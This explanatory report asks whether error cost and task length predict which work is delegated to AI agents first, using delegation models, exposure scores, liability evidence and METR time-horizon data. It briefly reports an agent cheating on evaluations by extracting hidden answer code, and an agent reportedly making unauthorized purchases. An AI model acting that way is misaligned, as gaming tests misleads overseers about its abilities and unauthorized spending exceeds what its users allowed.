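# Error tolerance and task length as predictors of where AI agents are deployed first

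## What is being predicted, and by what?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records in a database, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to use. Such agents have been on public sale since about 2025, and their adoption has been very uneven. Programmers give them a lot of work, while doctors and nurses give them little. Software made up about half of the agent activity in one large sample. Yet the language models inside these agents score highly on both medical exam questions and programming problems, so someone forecasting from test scores alone would have expected adoption in the two fields to be more similar.

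One hypothesis is that AI agents are deployed first on short tasks where mistakes do little harm. A programmer whose agent writes a faulty function can run the tests, see them fail and discard the code, whereas a nurse cannot take back a wrong dose. If the hypothesis is right, it also matters for safety, because the first failures will come from the kinds of work that agents enter first. Testing the hypothesis requires a clear outcome and clear rival predictors, and published studies differ on both.

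### Delegation and deployment

Delegation means handing a task to an agent to carry out, as opposed to doing the task oneself with an AI's help, however heavy the use. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), an index of the work that agents could take over, gives two examples in which the amount of help an AI provides doesn't match how much of the task can be delegated. A radiologist writes a report faster with a model but still has to read the images and sign the report. A chat-only model saved a bookkeeper little time in reconciling a bank statement against a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can do the whole job.

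The index grades each task by AI's role in it. At the lowest level, AI has no meaningful role. The next level is augmentation, in which a person does the task and the AI assists at each step. In partial delegation, the agent carries out substantial steps by itself, but a person still performs at least one essential step or corrects the work before anyone uses it. In full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. In both kinds of delegation, the agent works for a stretch without human direction. The index also records what keeps a task at a lower level: the need for a physical body, a law or license that requires a human, the need for personal trust, or reliance on systems or data that an agent would not normally have access to.

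Deployment is the regular use of an agent for work that has real consequences. A hospital that tests a scheduling agent on last year's appointments has delegated a task to the agent but has not deployed it.

### Four layers of AI's reach

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) separate four layers that studies of AI and work often conflate. Each layer lies roughly inside the one before. Capability is what AI could technically do. Availability is what workers could do with existing tools. Observed use is what workers do with those tools. The last layer, which the paper calls delegated exposure, is the work that people have committed to AI by building it into a workflow.

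These steps can be far apart, as with the bank statement. A model may be able to match payments to ledger entries a year before any accounting package offers the feature. Once one does, the bookkeeper may try it on a few awkward months and go on reconciling the rest herself. She has delegated the task only when the agent does it every month and she checks just what it could not match. The consequences of errors should matter most at that final step, because a person who only asks for help sees each answer before acting on it.

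Most large records of AI use are conversation logs, which do not reach the final layer. Lee and colleagues say this is because a task may run over several sessions or share a session with other tasks, and because a prompt commits the worker to so little that the same log entry could come from idle curiosity or real reliance. They instead use skill files, which are written instructions that equip an agent for a particular job and which practitioners publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their index compares about 888,000 of these files with descriptions of occupational tasks and scores each occupation by the average similarity in meaning.

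A skill file is better evidence than a chat log that someone intends to hand work over. It is weaker evidence of deployment, because it does not establish that an agent ever ran the instructions on real work. It also does not establish that the writer belongs to the occupation whose tasks the file resembles. In the ranking of 748 occupations, computer programmers come first and oral and maxillofacial surgeons last. Agents' inability to do manual work could alone explain the surgeons' position, since roofers and tire builders are also near the bottom. A useful comparison of medicine with programming has to exclude manual work and look at tasks that an agent could do in either field.

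### O*NET, the common list of tasks

Researchers need a common description of what people do at work to compare occupations. Most use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, their tasks and their working conditions. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET. The database has detailed data on 923 occupations (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026).

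The basic unit is the task statement, a sentence that describes one duty in one occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 of them. The samples in O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) include two tasks for cardiologists, calculating valve areas from blood flow measurements and giving emergency care for a cardiac arrest. For most occupations, people who do the job rate each task for importance, relevance and frequency, the three scales in O*NET's *Task Ratings*. Importance runs from 1 to 5, and frequency has seven bands, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance at least 3, and otherwise as supplemental. None of the three scales measures how long a task takes.

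Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so O*NET has a separate list of 2,087 Detailed Work Activities for comparing occupations. Each activity links to several task statements (O*NET, *Tasks to DWAs*), and the grouping can be loose. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks across a counter and an online merchant who e-mails confirmations.

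O*NET's *Work Context* file, a different part of the database, describes the physical and social conditions of jobs. It has ratings on 57 elements for 911 occupations, including how serious the result of a mistake would usually be. Each rating applies to a whole occupation rather than a single task, so the cardiologist's valve calculation and her response to a cardiac arrest share one value, which is awkward for a hypothesis about tasks.

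### What an exposure score measures

An exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They count a task as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. No loss of quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped.

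Raters gave each task one of three main labels. E0 means no such saving. E1 means that the model alone, through an ordinary chat window, would be enough. E2 means that the model alone would not be enough, but that one could easily imagine software built on top of it that would. The team then combined the labels into three scores for each occupation:

- α = the share of tasks with label E1
- β = the share with E1, plus half the share with E2
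- ζ = the share with E1 or E2

Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. For example, a hypothetical occupation might have three core tasks, labeled E1, E2 and E0, and one supplemental task labeled E2. The weights are 2, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. Then α is 2/7, or 0.29, β is (2 + 1 + 0.5)/7, or 0.50, and ζ is 5/7, or 0.71. The same job's exposure ranges from 29% to 71% depending on how much weight is given to E2 tasks, which rely on imagined software.

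These scores are judgments made by members of the research team, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes scores of this type as black boxes because readers see the rubric and the number but not the reasoning that connects them. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) stress that the scores describe the technology of early 2023. They also report that mean exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6 when other researchers applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters.

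A high exposure score also does not mean that anyone uses AI for the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this point about β, which other researchers use widely. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) adds that low use can badly understate what AI can do where organizations are slow to adopt it. Exposure cannot be observed directly, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) concludes that researchers who use an exposure score have to show that it is valid. Predicting delegation successfully would be one kind of evidence for a score's validity, but Eloundou and colleagues never promised that their scores would do this. They expected trust, regulation and cost to shape adoption, and did not forecast its timing.

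In its appendix, "GPTs are GPTs" gives the label E2 both to scheduling a dining reservation and to prescribing medication such as antibiotics and steroids. Prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic is a much more serious mistake than booking a table at the wrong hour, but the scoring rule does not account for the difference. However, the note on the prescribing example says that a human must still make the final decision, and the paper reports that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with tasks where rules or norms call for human oversight. To the extent that raters gave such tasks lower scores, the exposure scores already partly reflect the cost of errors.

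### How a benchmark score differs

To produce a benchmark score, researchers give a system a fixed set of problems and count how many it gets right. An exposure score of the Eloundou type is a rater's estimate from a one-sentence description, and no system attempts the work. Benchmarks therefore give firm information about a narrow set of problems, usually ones that are easy to grade. Exposure scores cover the whole economy but are only as accurate as the rater's estimates. Some research connects the two approaches. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked ten applications of AI, such as speech recognition, to the 52 human abilities in O*NET, and scored occupations by the abilities they require. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, tests agents on real remote-work projects.

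Benchmark scores and exposure scores both count as capability measures. The Eloundou score fits better here than under availability, because its E2 category covers software that nobody had yet built. Lee and colleagues classify it as availability because it concerns models paired with software. The index in *The Delegation Divide* is also a capability measure, despite its name, since its ratings are language models' judgments of what agents could feasibly do. It doesn't measure capability alone, though. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tell raters to ignore what the law allows, but they keep the radiology report at the lower levels partly because a licensed radiologist must sign it.

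Like the exposure rule, a simple pass rate does not account for how serious an error is. An agent that passes 95 problems in 100 gets the same score whether its five failures were harmless or disastrous.

### The hypothesis

Error cost is the loss caused by one failure that nobody catches in time, including repair, liability and harm to other people. It tends to be low for reversible actions, whose effects someone can easily undo. Checking cost is what it takes for a person or a test to find out whether the work is right. When it is low, fewer failures slip through. Error tolerance is the highest failure rate at which handing over a task is still worthwhile, and it falls as error cost rises. Task length is the time a competent person needs for the task. It can differ greatly from the running time, which is how long the agent works before it stops or a person steps in.

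The hypothesis is that, among tasks agents can do equally well, people first hand over those that are short and in which errors do little harm, and that error tolerance and task length predict delegation better than capability measures do.

The claim that error tolerance and task length predict where AI agents are deployed first has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a forecaster who knows error tolerance, task length and the capability measures predicts deployment better than one who knows only the capability measures. In the strong form, a forecaster who knows only error tolerance and task length beats one who knows only the capability measures. The comparison has to use tasks or occupations that neither forecaster has seen, because extra variables nearly always improve the fit to data already in hand. The strong form implies the weak one, since a forecaster who knows error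 tolerance and task length need not get worse by learning the capability scores too. The weak form could still be true without the strong one if capability explained most of the pattern and error tolerance mattered only where the capability measures left the prediction close.

The weak form is wrong if, among tasks at which agents succeed equally often, dangerous and long ones go to agents as early as safe and short ones. The strong form is easier to refute, because it fails if a good capability measure predicts the order of deployment better than error cost and length do, even if both of those matter.

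Whether the strong form holds may depend on which tasks are compared. If they include roofing and surgery, almost any capability measure will predict deployment well, because it separates screen work from manual work. Capability varies little among screen tasks when agents can do nearly all of them, so the effects of other differences between tasks are easier to see. Beating capability scores from 2023 would also be weaker evidence for the strong form than beating current scores.

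Task length is already partly a measure of capability. Evaluators often summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. If people keep long tasks for themselves only because agents fail at them more often, then length is just a proxy for capability. The phrase "equally well" in the hypothesis rules this out by requiring length to make a difference even between tasks with the same success rate.

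## Why would the cost of an error decide whether an agent gets the work?

An employer who hands a task to an agent saves on labor and takes on the agent's failures in place of the person's. Suppose that a person does the task for w and fails with probability q, while an agent does it for a and succeeds with probability p. A failure costs C in either case, including the value of the lost work. The task then costs w + qC on average with the person and a + (1 − p)C with the agent. Delegation pays when the agent's figure is lower, that is, when

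p > 1 − q − (w − a)/C

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) has the same condition for a worker who delegates without checking. In its model, C is the worker's gain from a success plus the worker's loss from a failure.

The last term in the condition is the labor saving divided by the cost of a failure, so it shrinks as failures become more expensive. With w = $100, a = $5 and q = 2%, error tolerance is 49.5% if a failure costs $200, so the agent has to succeed about half the time. If a failure costs $10,000, error tolerance falls to 2.95% and the agent has to succeed about 97% of the time. The required success rate never exceeds the person's own 98%, however large C becomes.

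| Cost of a failure | Success rate the agent needs | Gain per task from an agent that succeeds 95% of the time | Gain per task from an agent that succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50.5% | $89 | $97 |
| $1,000 | 88.5% | $65 | $105 |
| $10,000 | 97.05% | −$205 | $195 |
| $100,000 | 97.9% | −$2,905 | $1,095 |

Because the person succeeds 98% of the time, the gain falls with error cost for the 95% agent and rises with it for the 99% agent. A high error cost is therefore a reason not to use agents only while they are less reliable than the people they would replace. Once they are more reliable, it becomes a reason to use them, and the gains are largest on the most dangerous tasks. Anyone who forecasts that agents will stay out of high-stakes work has to assume that they still fail more often than people do there.

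An employer also has to find out how reliable the agent is, which takes longer when the task requires higher reliability. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 50.5% of the time, an employer needs to see five successes in a row. For 97.05%, it needs 101 in a row, or more trials if any fail. So tasks with costly errors may go to agents later, even when the agents are already good enough. Evaluations such as OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compared the quality, speed and cost of work by experts and models, help to estimate the other quantities in the rule. C is harder to estimate in a test because it depends on what people do with the work.

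### When a check pays

The rule so far assumes that nobody looks at the work before it takes effect. Suppose instead that a check costs k and catches a share φ of the agent's failures, and that a person redoes the task whenever the check finds one. Each caught failure saves C but costs w for the second attempt, which may itself fail. In a simplified version of the model by Huang and colleagues, the check pays when

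(1 − p) × φ × [(1 − q)C − w] > k

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a failure costs $10,000 and a test catches 99% of failures, the test saves an average of about $960 per task, before the cost of the test itself. At $10 per test, it is well worth running. It cuts the average cost of a failure from $10,000 to $397, most of which is the cost of a second attempt, including the risk that it fails too. If the employer runs the same test on the person's work, the success rate the agent needs drops from 97% to 74%.

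A task can tolerate errors that would be very expensive if they got through, as long as they are likely to be caught first. A bug in payment software could cost a company a lot of money, but a good set of automated tests may find it before any customer does.

Checking an AI's work can take more than half as long as doing the work unaided and still catch few errors. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched expert labels on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output did so in 39.5%. From these rates and the reading times, they infer that checking took 62% as long as an unaided reading and caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The calculation covers only one clinician, who was receiving advice rather than delegating, so it doesn't estimate how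 well radiologists check AI in general.

Human checkers can also get worse because of the AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. It also describes a "reliability paradox" in which people get less practice when the AI rarely fails, so an employer must have them do a larger share of cases unaided to keep their skills. In the paper's model of radiology, that share is above nine cases in ten, which would use up most of the labor saving that made delegation attractive.

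Using another AI as the checker is cheaper, but it still lets errors through. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested this on 1,676 difficult finance questions. One model answered, another estimated whether the answer was right, and the system released answers that reached a confidence of 0.90. After one round it released 31.7% of the answers, and 13.5% of those were wrong. A second round of revision raised the share released to 62.9%, of which 14.4% were wrong. In the worked example, a 14% failure rate would be acceptable only if a failure cost less than about $790, before counting the cost of the checker, and failures in much financial work would cost more than that.

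The timing of a check matters as well. In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either with a single check at the end or with checks along the way. Checks at points their model selected reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred them. Checking every step would also avoid cascading mistakes, but it could take as long as doing the job by hand, and one participant in an earlier part of the study would rather have done the task themselves.

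Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that careful monitoring can make a person the cheaper choice for high-consequence work. In the rule, the cost of checking, k, is subtracted from the labor saving. If a person would do a task for $100 and an agent would do it for $5, checking that costs $95 or more cancels the saving, and delegation is worthwhile only if the result is more reliable.

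### Why a small improvement can change everything

In the worked example with a failure cost of $10,000, an employer should keep every such task with people if it knows that the agent succeeds 97.0% of the time, but delegate all of them if it knows that the rate is 97.1%. The employer has no reason to split identical tasks between people and the agent, because if delegating one saves money, delegating the next saves the same amount. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reaches a similar all-or-nothing result for firms that compare people and AI by their risk-adjusted cost.

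Huang and colleagues show that a worker's ability to spot errors can have the same effect. A worker who gets slightly better at it may switch from doing every task by hand to delegating every task and checking the results. If a worker is poor at spotting errors, a small improvement in the AI may lead them to delegate everything without checking, and the quality of the work can then fall.

Actual adoption should be more gradual, because tasks under the same job title have different error costs and employers disagree about how reliable an agent is. Huang and colleagues also find that partial delegation reappears if each additional bit of delegation costs more than the last. But where many tasks are nearly identical, as in invoice processing, slow progress in reliability could still produce a sudden change in use. Low use would then be a weak predictor of use a few months later.

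### Delay and reversibility

The same mistake can cost more the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent sets up a billing rule that overcharges 20 customers a day, and each overcharge costs the firm $10 to correct. If an employee notices on the first day, the mistake costs $200. If nobody notices for 50 days, it costs $10,000, and the success rate the agent needs rises from about 50% to 97%.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of checking work as proportional to this delay, the time before the true outcome is known, because the person who approved the work is answerable for it in the meantime. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to go wrong. An experienced checker can anticipate some outcomes without waiting, but charges more. Catalini and colleagues think this is why the first widely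 adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. They offer this to explain a familiar pattern and do not test whether differences in capability explain it better.

Noticing a mistake quickly helps most when someone can still undo it. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible. Their examples of irreversible actions are sending an email to an outsider, deleting a database and making a financial trade, and they recommend tighter limits on an agent's authority for such actions. Purchases are a borderline case, since some sellers give refunds. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions that OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorization.

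Many jobs include both reversible and irreversible actions, so an employer can divide them. An agent can draft a hundred letters to customers while a person reads and sends them. The agent then does most of the work, but the person takes the step that could make an error expensive. This makes occupations harder to compare, because agents may be widely used in a risky occupation but do only its reversible parts.

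### Who bears the loss

In a decision to delegate, C is only the part of the loss that the decision-maker bears. Suppose a failure does $10,000 of damage, but the firm that deploys the agent pays only $200 and customers or the public bear the rest. The firm will delegate once the agent's success rate passes 50.5%. If the agent succeeds 51% of the time, the firm gains $1 per task, while the expected loss to everyone else rises by $4,606 per task. A task can therefore look error-tolerant to the firm even when its errors do serious harm to other people.

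The same gap can exist between a worker and an employer. In the main numerical example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. The worker gains from delegating without checking the AI's output whenever the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer would gain only above 8.7 units, and no task in the example takes more than 5. A rational worker would therefore delegate every task above 1.4 units, even though the employer would be better off if the worker did them.

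Catalini and colleagues predict that competition will increasingly push firms to deploy unchecked agents where agents are cheap to run but too expensive for people to check. The firms would keep the savings and leave much of the risk to others. If so, agents would also spread to some work where errors do serious harm, provided that the harm falls on someone else. This would be an exception to the hypothesis because error cost here includes harm to others, but not if it covered only the deployer's own losses.

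The law determines who pays for an agent's errors, and much of it is unsettled. In most commercial settings, contracts between suppliers and users decide this, according to *New tech old law UKJT considers liability for AI harm*, a commentary on the UK by the law firm Shoosmiths. Clients of professional firms can still bring negligence claims. Courts have fined law firms for citing cases that AI had invented, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Developers may also have to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes one developer's warning to investors that it could face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". In a 2026 case described in *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a German court held Google liable for false AI answers and rejected the defense that users knew not to trust them blindly.

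Economists and legal scholars disagree more about who should be liable than about whether liability affects behavior. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider products such as self-driving cars that could cause a disaster too large for anyone to pay for in full. They find that charging the producer more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, writes that consumers have little financial reason to avoid risky AI products, since their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using such products.

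### A model with the opposite result

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, find that a higher failure cost lowers the success rate that an agent needs. They compare an agent with a chat assistant instead of a person. In their model, people prefer the agent when

p ≥ R + K/C

where R is the chat assistant's success rate and K is the extra cost of the agent in time and interruptions. If K is $20, the agent has to beat the assistant by 10 percentage points when a failure costs $200, but by only 0.2 points when it costs $10,000. Alpay and Alpay conclude that tasks with very high failure costs favor earlier use of agents.

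The result assumes that K is positive, meaning that the agent is the more expensive option and people choose it because it fails less often. If the alternative is the person in the worked example, R is 98% and K is −$95, and the formula becomes the delegation rule from the start of this section, so raising C raises the required success rate. Alpay and Alpay note that the agent need not be more reliable than the assistant, and can even be less reliable, if it adds no time or interruptions.

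Their assumption fits some real uses. A company might pay for an agent to reread every contract after its lawyers have finished, which costs more but may catch an expensive mistake. Agents used as an extra safeguard could therefore appear early in high-stakes work. When an agent replaces paid labor, it is usually the cheaper option, and the ordinary rule applies. In both cases, as the cost of an error (C) grows, the choice depends less on price and more on which option fails less often.

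### Do firms decide this way?

Few managers write down values for p and C. The rule could still predict their behavior if expensive failures make them hold back from using agents, whether through calculation, habit or fear of being sued. Evidence on liability, insurance and attitudes to loss is relevant here, although most of it concerns AI in general rather than agents.

The best evidence on liability is a randomized experiment with more than a thousand US managers, described in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). Some managers received information about possible new rules, and others were reminded that existing tort, labor and civil rights law already covers AI. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports that all the treatments reduced the number of business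 processes in which managers intended to adopt AI. The average was about 3.4 processes. The reminder about existing law is the most useful comparison because it changed only how much managers thought about legal consequences, while the technology and the law stayed the same. However, the experiment measured intentions and took place before agents were on general sale.

A more recent experiment is harder to interpret. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. Managers who considered complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale than those who considered standardized tasks, and they attached slightly more importance to human oversight. But the complex tasks required judgment, context and independent problem-solving, so managers may have doubted that AI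 could do them. The result fits this explanation about as well as it fits one based on the cost of errors.

Firms also cite legal risk as a reason for not using AI. In Eurostat's 2025 data, 53.6% of EU firms that had considered AI but were not using it cited unclear legal consequences (AI Council at BCCI, *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*). More of them, 70.3%, cited lack of expertise, while only 17.8% said AI would not be useful. These firms make up only about 11% of those in the survey's scope, which excludes the financial sector. Among all medium-sized and large firms, only about 8% cited legal uncertainty (Markeviciute, 2026, *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*). Legal uncertainty is also not quite the same as a high expected loss, since a firm may hold back because it cannot estimate C at all.

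People interviewed for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) described one project that failed because the parties could not agree on who would be liable if the algorithm failed. Others said their firms hardly used AI for important decisions and had started with low-risk work. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), interviewees worried about lawsuits, losing a professional license and damage to their reputation if they were wrong. Some vendors offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the payment does not restore a firm's reputation. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have gone further and begun to block outside agents from customer accounts.

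Insurance could weaken the effect of error cost by replacing a rare large loss with a regular premium. A fair premium would not change the average cost in the rule, but insurance would matter to a firm that a single failure could bankrupt. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulated this with language models playing the firms, and adoption reached 84% with insurance and 75% without. Real firms may respond differently. In July 2026, Carrier Management reported growing interest in standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies, although nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them. Other insurers sell separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. If a firm's ordinary policy excludes AI and it does not buy a separate one, the firm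 bears the whole loss.

People's attitudes to AI errors may make the real threshold higher than the calculated one. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarizes research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people punished an algorithm's errors more than identical errors by a human. If an employer in the worked example therefore treats an agent's failure as costing $20,000 and a person's as costing $10,000, the agent has to succeed 98.5% of the time, more often than the person does. The person's own success rate is the limit only if both kinds of failure cost the same. Where customers, courts or managers judge agents more harshly, agents could remain shut out of dangerous work for some time after they become safer than people at it.

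## Why does the length of a task matter?

A longer task costs more in wages, so an employer saves more by handing it to an agent. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Whether long tasks are worth delegating depends on whether the savings or the risk of failure grows faster, so an employer needs to know how an agent's success rate changes with task length. The best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reports their time horizons.

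### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or times from its own test runs.

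An agent then attempts every task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In a post on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) rearranges the formula to give the length at which the agent reaches any chosen success rate:

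t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, when METR published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their running times are usually much shorter than the task lengths. A long list of short jobs does not count as a long task, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a single task of many hours when each repair exposes a new fault.

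### The newest horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models then had horizons of under two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model, even after raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

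On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

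The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an agent can do any eight-hour piece of work. Most of the tasks in its older set involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project may finish an eight-hour task much faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*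 (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar growth, but the horizons differed widely in length.

The measured times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changes by more than 10%. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task an agent can handle today, but a decision to delegate depends on that length.

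Some agents also cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. An employer who relies on automatic tests has the same problem, because an agent can pass a test without doing the work properly.

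### From 50% to 99.9%

Few employers would delegate work that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task can be at higher success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, that a mistake at any step ruins the whole task, and that the risk is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. This is a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

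p = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes or less.

METR's logistic curve gives shorter lengths at high success rates. A third option is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

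p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If k is below 1, each extra minute adds less risk than the one before. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 10-hour horizon. The logistic curve's slope and the Weibull curve's k (about 0.67) both come from GPT-5's two horizons, so those two curves agree at 80%.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
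|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |

At a 99.9% success rate, the longest estimate is about 26 times the shortest, although all three curves have the same 50% horizon. The figures also depend on the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over one hour, whereas the constant-hazard model predicts almost four hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

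METR's data do not show which curve is right. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, but the Weibull curve and several others did about as well. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

High reliability is hard to measure partly because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and a few such failures can change the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. So nobody has measured the reliability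 that dangerous work requires, and any figure for it depends on the choice of curve.

### Length and error cost together

A success rate that depends on length can go straight into the delegation rule. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and makes an error in 2% of tasks, whatever their length. An agent costs $5 for each hour that the person would have needed, and it has a 10-hour horizon with a constant hazard. Nobody checks the work, and nobody retries a failed task. If an error costs C, delegating a task of t hours pays when

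(0.98 − 0.5^(t/10)) × C < 95 × t

The left side is the extra cost of the agent's errors, and the right side is the labor saving. For short tasks, the chance of failure grows by about 7 percentage points per hour of task length. If an error costs $1,000, that adds about $69 an hour in expected losses, less than the $95 saved, so delegating saves money at any task length. If an error costs $10,000, the expected losses rise to about $690 an hour, and only tasks of up to about 20 minutes are worth delegating.

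| Cost of an error | Tasks worth delegating if that is the whole loss | Tasks worth delegating if the wasted work is an additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Any length | Up to 9.5 hours |
| $2,000 | Up to 62 minutes, and again above about 10 hours | Up to 55 minutes |
| $10,000 | Up to 20 minutes, and again above about 103 hours | Up to 20 minutes |

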